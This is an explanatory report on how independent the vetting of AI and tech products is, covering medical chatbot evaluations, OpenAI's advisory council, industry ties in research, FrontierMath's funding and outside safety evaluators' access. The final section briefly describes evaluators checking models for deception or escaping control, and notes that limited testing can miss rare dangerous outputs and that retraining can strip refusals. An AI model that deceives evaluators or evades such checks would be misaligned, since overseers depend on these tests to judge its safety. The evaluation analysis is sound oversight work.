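The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, objected on the same day. It said the claim that the AI had done better than the average candidate was dubious, because Babylon had used revision materials that didn't necessarily represent the real exam. It also argued that a GP has to weigh a patient's physical, psychological and social circumstances, which a knowledge test can't capture. The college has an interest in defending its members' jobs, but it also knew the exam better than anyone else, and it was right that the knowledge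 test is only one part of qualifying as a GP.

The comparison with seven doctors was closer to real vetting because the AI could have done worse than all of them. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong reviewed it in The Lancet later in 2018 and pointed out that doctors had entered the symptoms, although Babylon had designed the system for the public. Doctors know which symptoms matter and what to call them, so the test was probably easier for the AI than real use would be.

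With only seven doctors, one weak performer could also lower the human average, and the researchers had not tested whether chance could explain the differences. In another part of the study, Babylon compared its system with earlier results for other symptom checkers, but used only 30 of the 45 original cases. Fraser and his co-authors concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse.

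They suggested ways to test Babylon's chatbot properly, starting with ordinary users, but didn't show that it was unsafe. A British oncologist, David Watkins, tested it himself and posted examples online in which he thought it had missed serious illness. In 2020 Babylon replied that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and complained about fewer than 100 of them, and that it had found genuine errors in 20.

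That is less than 1%, but the percentage means little because Watkins was looking for faults, not sampling ordinary conversations, and Babylon itself decided which complaints were justified. Still, an outsider with no special access found 20 errors that the company accepted as real. Babylon collapsed in 2023 because it ran out of money, which doesn't show how good the chatbot was.

### ChatGPT Health

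OpenAI relied much more heavily on physicians when it launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. The product lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it supports medical care and isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) has a section headed "Built with physicians", which describes two years of work with more than 260 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to OpenAI, they gave feedback on the models' answers more than 600,000 times, an average of about 2,300 times each.

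#### What the physicians did

Physicians rated example answers and explained what was wrong with them. They also helped OpenAI write HealthBench, a benchmark that tests how well a model handles health conversations. HealthBench had 5,000 conversations when OpenAI published it in 2025. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of what a good answer should or shouldn't contain. Each item is worth points, with deductions for harmful content. An AI model checks an answer against the rubric and adds up the points.

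This work is useful and has some advantages over the exam questions that Babylon used. A physician can write a rubric that rewards a model for expressing uncertainty or asking about a missing detail, which a multiple-choice question can't do. But the physicians who write a rubric define what a good answer looks like. They don't need to know how the finished product scored, and they can't stop its release if it scores badly.

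A good average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose the rubric for a message about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and a total of 15 points for clear language, sensible questions and a good explanation. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 15 out of 25, or 60%, unless the rubric also deducts points for the omission. That failure would barely change an average taken over thousands of conversations.

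Rating answers during development is similar. A physician may reject an answer, but OpenAI uses the rejection to improve the model, and the physician may never see whether the next version does better. The feedback was collected over two years, so much of it must also have concerned older models. The figure of 600,000 shows how much work the physicians did, but not how many answers they considered dangerous. To judge whether the product was safe, a reader would need that number for the version on sale.

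OpenAI tested its models on HealthBench, using standards that physicians had helped to set. The models could have scored badly, so in that sense the company vetted its own product. But people who read that more than 260 physicians worked on ChatGPT Health may well assume that those physicians tested it and were satisfied.

#### The Mount Sinai test

A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health itself within days of its launch. They wrote 60 scenarios in 21 medical specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgently each patient needed care. The team then collected 960 responses by giving ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each scenario, which varied details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance coverage, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

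The results appeared in Nature Medicine in February. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians thought necessary. It did well in textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. The failures came in less obvious cases, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In one asthma case, the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

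The researchers also found that alerts directing people to a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

The test was smaller than the number of responses suggests. Sixteen versions of the same asthma attack are much less informative than 16 different illnesses, and most of the 60 scenarios were not emergencies. The 52% figure therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers picked. Even so, they tested the product people were using, and OpenAI had no say over whether they published.

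#### The reply from Macquarie University

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, thought that the Mount Sinai team's test of ChatGPT Health had created many of the failures it found. They pointed out that the team had made the chatbot choose one of four letters, A to D, for the level of urgency. The team had also given it instructions that real users don't give, which were to rely only on the information in the message and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

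Coiera had also criticised Babylon's tests in 2018, so he had no record of being lenient towards medical chatbots. Both times he objected that the test didn't resemble real use. Babylon's test had probably made the AI look too good, while he and his colleagues now argued that Mount Sinai's had made it look too bad.

They gave five AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 17 scenarios, sometimes with the exam-style instructions and sometimes as the kind of message a patient might type. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time with the instructions and 70.1% of the time without them. The difference was much larger when the researchers took a single asthma emergency and changed only whether the model had to answer with a letter:

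| Model | Correct when it had to choose a letter | Correct in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models recommended emergency care in free-text answers but usually picked a less urgent option when the format was multiple choice. A test that records only the letter chosen would make these models look dangerous even though the advice a patient would normally read was correct.

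This is a serious objection to treating 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health fails real patients. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia. They tested the kind of model behind it through a programming interface, and the product may behave differently. AI models wrote the scenarios under one researcher's direction, and two of the models being tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the free-text answers. The messages contained no follow-up questions or answers, so this test wasn't a realistic conversation either.

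Their additional tests with Mount Sinai's own prompts complicate this explanation. GPT-5.2, which had mostly failed the Macquarie asthma case when it had to choose a letter, recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of Mount Sinai's asthma case under the same kind of instructions. Claude Opus, which had been perfect on the Macquarie case, recommended it in only 7. Claude Opus also got only 9 of 16 right for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes that every model had always recognised in the Macquarie scenarios. When the researchers removed the exam-style instructions from Mount Sinai's prompts, some models improved and others got worse.

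The format and the exact wording of the case both matter, and multiple choice alone probably can't explain what Mount Sinai found. If GPT-5.2 handles Mount Sinai's emergencies correctly and ChatGPT Health did not, something about the product may have made it worse than the model, and only a test of the product could have revealed that. The Macquarie experiments also do not address the finding about suicide alerts. Even in the more natural condition, the models chose the wrong level of urgency about 30% of the time, though some of those errors were presumably overcautious.

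#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since replaced the models. It said in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant, the version available to free users, was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care. By then physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers.

The announcement also described a test in which physicians answered typical health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared their answers with the models'. Across 3,500 responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. GPT-5.5 Instant also missed fewer warning signs than either group.

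This comparison is better evidence than the number of physicians involved, because the panel could have preferred the human answers. But it was OpenAI's own test, on conversations it considered representative, and the announcement doesn't mention whether the panel knew which answers came from AI. The results for typical questions also don't show how the model handles the rare, ambiguous emergencies that caused trouble in January.

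OpenAI also reported that the share of health answers its automatic monitors flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It gave no starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. The difference matters because hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health.

OpenAI later made the health feature available throughout the United States. It also redesigned the feature so that people could use their connected records in ordinary chats, because more than 70% of early testers were still asking their health questions there. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, said its latest models correctly sent people to emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided unnecessary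 referrals 99% of the time.

A model that met OpenAI's figure would miss at most one emergency in 100, whereas Mount Sinai's researchers found that ChatGPT Health missed about one in two in January. Better models could explain some of the difference, and easier cases or a more natural format could explain the rest. The researchers have published their prompts, so anyone with access to the current product could run them and record its full advice as well as the letter it chooses. A good result would be strong evidence of improvement, provided the prompts weren't in the models' training data.

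A man in Florida has sued OpenAI, claiming that dangerous advice from ChatGPT delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung. He wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators, not chosen by OpenAI, find it safe. Asked about the lawsuit, Alexander said that attributing people's medical decisions entirely to chatbots is an oversimplification, and she pointed to the company's extensive physician-led testing.

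### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced this council on 14 October 2025, after families had begun suing the company over suicides they linked to ChatGPT. It had eight members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. They included researchers from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford who specialised in psychology, psychiatry and the effects of technology on young people.

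OpenAI said in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that the council's members would advise it, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It had already consulted some of them about parental controls, and their comments shaped the wording of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI didn't claim that the council would test or approve its products, and said "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

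Hours later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. The next day he defended the plan, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing its approach to age limits for films (Fortune, 2025). Someone who saw both announcements might reasonably have assumed that the new mental health experts were comfortable with the plan.

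OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisors unanimously opposed "adult mode" when the company briefed them on it in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach".

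OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead anyway. Its system for estimating users' ages had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have let through about 12 million of OpenAI's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18.

OpenAI didn't tell the public about the council's opposition at the time. On 27 February, it wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was working closely with experts from the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. That was probably true, and the members may have thought the feature was a good idea. In April, Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website, published a document that also described the council as guiding OpenAI's work.

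Companies often have good reasons to keep advice confidential. Advisers may speak more frankly in private, and a company might stop asking difficult questions if every objection became public. But when the advice is private, the public can't tell from a list of advisers what they think of a product. OpenAI could have listed the same people whether they supported or opposed adult mode, so their presence on the list was almost no evidence either way. A resignation would have been more informative, but an adviser who resigns gives up the chance to influence the next decision.

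#### What happened to adult mode

OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. It told the Financial Times that before deciding, it wanted to study over a longer period how erotic conversations affect people and what happens when users become attached to a chatbot. The council had very similar worries, so its advice may have had some influence after all.

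Employees and investors also objected, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. Employees questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors saw a risk to the company's reputation and little profit. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says the advisers objected too, but suggests that the investors may have been decisive. It also reports that when engineers trained models on sexual material, the models produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

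The council evidently couldn't veto the product, since OpenAI planned to go ahead when it first heard the council's objections and changed course only about two months later. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the council's arguments contributed to the reversal. In September, adult mode still had no launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

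By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six council members instead of eight. Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, and Sara Johansen of Stanford were no longer listed. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) identified Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. An expert may have more influence on a product as an employee than as an occasional adviser, but Johansen now speaks publicly about OpenAI's safeguards as a company executive.

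## How independent are academics who study technology companies or build AI benchmarks?

OpenAI chose the members of its wellbeing council and decided what to do with their advice. University researchers usually have more freedom, because a university pays their salaries and they can publish results that a company dislikes. But many also take grants from technology companies, write papers with company employees, or need data that only a company has, and readers often don't know about these ties.

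### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The clearest evidence of hidden ties comes from research on social media, not AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 articles by 1,210 authors in Science, Nature, PNAS and four of their sister journals. The researchers looked for years in which each author had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from one of them, or written a paper with one of their employees. They searched a public database of scientific papers and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked every job and grant by hand against another source.

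A paper counted as tied if at least one author had such a connection within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at Nature, four at PNAS and five at Science. By this measure, 49% of the papers were tied (43% to 55%). Only 20% disclosed a tie in their affiliations, acknowledgements or competing-interests section. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

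Editors and reviewers had ties as well. Academics edited 167 of the papers, and 35% of those had an editor with ties. The published papers disclosed none of these editors' ties. Of the papers that editors with ties handled, 11% were by the editor's own recent co-authors. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties. Journals rarely name reviewers, but 30% of the 82 whose names were public had ties.

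Of the 295 papers, 194 had a tied author or editor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used the figure for named reviewers to estimate how many of the other papers had a tied reviewer. This brought the total to about 80% (74% to 85%), so at most one paper in five would be free of ties at every stage. This estimate is the least certain because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't. The 49% for authors is probably too low. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with the public sources, the sources showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

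The study describes the remaining fifth as independent of industry influence, but the researchers counted only ties to companies. The most common tie was a joint paper with a company employee. A professor who wrote one paper with a Microsoft researcher three years ago and now studies Instagram counts as tied, as does one whom Meta has funded for a decade. The first professor may well be independent, since nobody at Microsoft controls their pay, data or right to publish.

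The researchers also didn't check whether papers with ties reached different conclusions from the rest, as Cochrane's reviewers did for drug trials. The papers with ties could be just as accurate, or more accurate if their authors had better data. These papers received roughly twice as much attention from other scientists, policymakers and the press, and better data could be one reason.

The ties were concentrated among a few people. Only 21% of the authors had one, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with three or more papers in the collection were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. The researchers can't tell whether companies seek out prominent scientists or help to make them prominent. Either way, a journalist will have trouble finding an expert without ties among the best-known names.

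The researchers listed their own ties in unusual detail. For example, Jevin West was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money, and a university centre that two of them belong to has taken money from Microsoft. They did not release their data because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't easily check how they classified each author.

### How common are company ties in AI research?

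Rates may differ in AI research, where most available counts cover only ties visible in the papers themselves. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. They found that 28% had at least one author who worked for a company, as did more than a third of those from 2024. Only 3% of all the papers came entirely from company employees, so most of the other papers with a company author were collaborations between companies and universities.

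Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for funding instead of employment. About 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged money from a large technology company. That is a minimum because it leaves out funding that authors didn't mention. The data end in 2022, just as the chatbot boom began.

| Papers | What counted as a tie | Share |
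|---|---|---|
| Social media, leading journals | An author's recent company job, grant or joint paper | 49% |
| Social media, leading journals | A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Language processing, 2000 to 2024 | A company employee among the authors | 28% |
| Leading AI conferences, 2018 to 2022 | Company funding acknowledged in the paper | 10% |

Company employees therefore appear as authors more than three times as often in language processing as in the social media papers. Papers print an author's employer under the title, but they may not disclose a professor's consulting fees or shares. The association that runs the field's main conferences did not require a conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, and they suggested adding a simple statement or checkbox to the submission form.

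How much a tie matters also depends on the subject of the paper. A company engineer who publishes a faster way to train models is not usually judging whether a product is safe. Ties are more worrying in papers about AI's effects on society, because their conclusions could lead to regulation. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

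### Why academics work with companies

Some research would be impossible without a company's help. Training a large AI model costs more than most university departments can afford, and collaborations between universities and companies have produced some of the best-known language models. Only a social media platform can change what thousands of its randomly chosen users see and record what they do next. If academics refuse to take part, the company's own employees may be the only people who can study the question, and they usually need permission to publish.

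Companies benefit too, because they can recruit students, gain public trust, and make their research more credible by having independent professors put their names on it. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, think that partnerships can be useful for developing new technology but are riskier when the results could affect how governments regulate the company. This distinction seems sensible, though it would rule out partnerships on some of the questions for which company data are most valuable.

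### How companies can influence research without interfering

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can shape what scientists conclude as a group by choosing whom to fund, without asking anyone to change a result. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection.

Suppose 100 honest researchers each publish one paper a year. Half of them study how users' choices cause harm on a platform, and the other half study how the platform's design does. The company that runs the platform gives 20 researchers in the first half enough money to publish three papers a year instead of one. The group now publishes 90 papers a year about users and 50 about design. Nobody has changed their mind and every paper may be sound, but someone who reads them all could easily conclude that users are the main problem. Over time,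 the funded researchers are also more likely to be promoted and become editors.

Companies in other industries have funded research on topics that draw attention away from their products. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. That link is real, but research on it doesn't address the role of sugar. In the 2026 count of social media papers, company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. This pattern would fit the same strategy, but companies may simply have funded people who were already interested in misinformation.

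A study's design can also favour a company even when all the study's figures are accurate. When Twitter examined whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts, it measured sharing after a note appeared and found a meaningful drop. But most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes reduced total sharing by a much smaller proportion than the measured drop.

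Control over data may be the most powerful of these methods, and it has no close equivalent in medicine. A university can buy a drug and test it without the manufacturer's help, but it can't get its own copy of Facebook to test. Heiss and Freiling point out that a platform can choose which researchers to work with, which data to share and how to define the categories in the data. If the company's software labels certain news sources as untrustworthy, academics who use those labels are partly relying on the company's judgement.

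### The Meta election studies

In August 2020, Facebook (2020) announced a large study of how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during that year's US election. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers. Stroud and Tucker already chaired committees at Social Science One, a partnership meant to give academics better access to the company's data.

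The academics accepted no money from the company, now called Meta, although it paid for the study. They registered their plans before analysing the data and had the final say over the analysis and the wording of the papers. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years and sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings.

The first four papers came out in July 2023. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. The change affected what people saw and how much they used the platforms, but the researchers found no clear effect on political attitudes after three months.

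Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for other projects. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent new features to test. The academics also never had the raw data about individual users. They could have gotten it by becoming temporary Meta employees, but they declined to stay independent. Instead, they checked Meta's code and watched its researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

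The academics also didn't always know what to ask for. Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or whether Meta had held something back. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

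Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the papers least likely to find large effects. The order made practical sense because the experiments were the quickest to analyse. But as a result, the first headlines were mostly favourable to Meta, while at least a dozen other papers were unfinished.

According to Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner and several of the academics said that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Some of the academics were longtime critics of the company, and the results of the experiments could have embarrassed it. This makes the papers much better evidence than a favourable study by Meta's own staff. In Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), Tucker said the findings showed the value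 of platforms sharing data with outside researchers.

Meta's public statement about the papers went further than the papers did. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Science objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. A three-month experiment during a heated campaign can't show the effects of years of use. The academics had at least persuaded Meta not to release the statement before the papers came out.

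#### The change to the algorithm

A more serious problem, which emerged later, was that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm while the academics were collecting data. These "break glass" measures were meant to reduce polarising content around the election. They affected Meta's usual feed, which the experiment compared with a time-ordered feed. If the usual feed was more reliable than normal in those months, the experiment would have made the algorithm look better than it normally was.

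One of the papers reported that the algorithm showed people less misinformation than the time-ordered feed did. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, says the temporary changes, which Meta reversed in March 2021, probably explain this. Meta replied that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. According to Heiss and Freiling, the researchers have acknowledged that the changes could have affected the results.

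Critics complain in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the changes to the usual feed. If Meta told the academics about the changes, the academics share the blame for omitting them. Their safeguards protected them from pressure by Meta, but readers still needed to know what the usual feed was like during the experiment.

In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), rejected an earlier article's claim that researchers had let industry partners control how they coded variables. They also denied that the research was part of an effort to clear platforms of responsibility. But they agreed that companies having so much power over access to data is a problem. The two sides therefore disagree less about the arrangement than about whether it damaged these papers.

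Some of the other criticism is weaker. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that one of the election experiments found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. The result was statistically significant by the usual test, but not after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Meta had used looser standards in its earlier research on the benefits of Facebook, and using a stricter standard for harms than for benefits can make the overall evidence misleading. But the correction is good practice, because a team that tests many outcomes is likely to find a few effects by chance. The academics also had the final say over the analysis.

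#### Access without permission

The European Union has tried to make this kind of permission unnecessary. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers the data they need to study serious risks to society. Heiss and Freiling support this approach but report that many platforms have interpreted the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without a clear explanation. The law concerns access to data, so academics who want to change people's feeds in an experiment would probably still need the company's cooperation.

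### FrontierMath

An AI developer can gain similar advantages by paying for a benchmark and keeping the answers. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A specialist typically needs hours to solve one, and the hardest can take days. The problems were new and unpublished so that AI models could not have learned the answers during training.

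Models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2% on Epoch's math benchmark. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25% (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Epoch revealed OpenAI's support for the benchmark at about the same time but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return. A contractor who had worked on the benchmark then complained publicly that the mathematicians involved had not been told about OpenAI's support.

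In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement to the public. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

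Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used them to guide o3's development. Nobody has shown that either statement was false. But OpenAI had run the test itself, and Epoch was still preparing the 50 problems that would allow an independent check.

#### What a holdout set protects against

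Problems that testers keep back in this way are called a holdout set. A model that has memorised solutions its developer gave it will do well on the problems whose solutions the developer has and much worse on the holdout set. If the two groups are equally hard and a model scores 60% on the first and 20% on the second, the higher score is probably misleading. If it scores about the same on both, it probably didn't memorise the answers.

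A holdout set can also show whether the way developers chose a model has inflated its score. Developers train many versions of a model and keep the ones that do best. If they choose by FrontierMath scores, the winner's score will reflect both ability and luck on those particular problems. The luck should disappear on problems that played no part in the choice.

But a holdout set of 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would usually score between about 13% and 37% on a set that small, just by chance. OpenAI was also due to receive the text of the 50 problems, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them. And OpenAI had hundreds of similar problems to practise on, an advantage over its competitors that a holdout set can't remove.

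#### What Epoch has changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about company funding and access before they started work. It now says on its FrontierMath page that it developed the benchmark with money from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also publishes a list of its funders and clients, but says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, gives developers less control. It consists of problems that no human has solved, each with a computer program that can check a proposed solution. Developers can't obtain the answers in advance because no one has them, and a correct solution is a real mathematical result no matter who paid for the test. Epoch owns the whole benchmark and sells access to the checking programs to anyone. OpenAI has been the only buyer so far, so Epoch still depends partly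 on OpenAI's money, but the public can see who has bought access.

The original benchmark also had errors unrelated to the secrecy. In June 2026, Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some may have been minor, but a wrong answer in the key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. Readers had worried mostly about whether OpenAI's score was honest, but the questions, which the mathematicians had vouched for, also needed checking.

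### Praise for a paper that MIT disavowed

Experts can also endorse a claim about AI too readily when no developer has asked them to. In November 2024, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which reported that scientists at a large company's laboratory had discovered 44% more materials with the help of an AI tool. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize in economics, and David Autor, another leading economist at MIT, praised the work in the press, evidently without examining its data.

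In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and how the laboratory could have achieved such gains. They couldn't resolve the scientist's doubts, so they took them to MIT. In May, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor were well qualified to judge the paper's economics, but questioning whether the experiment could have happened as described required knowledge of materials.

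## What may outside safety evaluators test, and what may they publish?

OpenAI gained an advantage over its competitors by paying for FrontierMath. Developers have even more control over pre-release safety testing. Outside evaluators look for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for signs that a model deceives people or might escape human control. The developer chooses the evaluators, decides what they can see, often reviews what they write, and summarises the results in a system card.

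### The invitation and the contract

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes three roles for outsiders in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can check how a company ran its own tests, test the model with their own methods, or lend expertise that the company's staff lack. Outsiders who only lend expertise provide the weakest evidence of independent vetting, because they are helping the company examine its own model. The Forum considers outside assessments a complement to internal work, not a replacement for it.

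OpenAI has used all three kinds of help. Before it released the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible. Few other organisations have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the work. It adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, outside teams ran their own tests of hacking, deception and other abilities. Other experts tried biological scenarios on a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests, then rated how much it would help a novice.

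An evaluator can test a model without the developer's invitation if anyone can download it. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the American nonprofit METR, lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and the developers took no part. METR can also test a closed model after its release, but by then the public is already using it.

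Evaluators who accept an invitation usually sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, evaluators may use their work in noncommercial research but may publish only with OpenAI's written approval. Under these terms, confidential information includes everything an unreleased model produces and everything the evaluator discovers by using it.

This definition of "unreleased" stops applying to a model once OpenAI releases it, but it also covers individual snapshots, which are versions saved during development. If an evaluator finds a serious fault in a snapshot and OpenAI releases a different version, the finding may stay confidential. Under another excerpt, confidentiality generally ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The contract's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator couldn't simply publish them for readers to judge.

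### How much an evaluator can see

AI companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access and matched them to the Code's standards.

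Evaluators with black-box access can send the model messages and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access gives them a partial view of how the model arrives at its answers and lets them train it further. With white-box access they can examine and change the calculations inside it. Charnock and colleagues also considered how much the developer tells the evaluators and how long it gives them:

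| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's reasoning and versions without safety training | Main topics of the training data, how well the safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance that the model has no obvious dangers |
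| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training and the probabilities behind each answer | Also detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Better estimates of the model's worst abilities and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate risk assessment, suitable when the decision to release depends on it |

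Even with the lowest level of access, evaluators can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. Proving that it doesn't have the ability is much harder. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, though it would come up often among millions of users. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities could calculate how likely that answer is, if they thought to check it. A model may also refuse to use an ability it has, and evaluators who can train it further may be able to remove the refusal.

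In practice, evaluators have often had less access than the lowest level. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Using public information, Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any leading developer had given outsiders more than 20 business days of access, or that outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Companies may have offered more in private.

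Developers have a good reason to be careful about outside access, since a leak could give competitors or criminals a model that was very expensive to train. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts and identifies seven kinds of security risk, including model theft and accidental exposure. Google supported the project, but the danger is real. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

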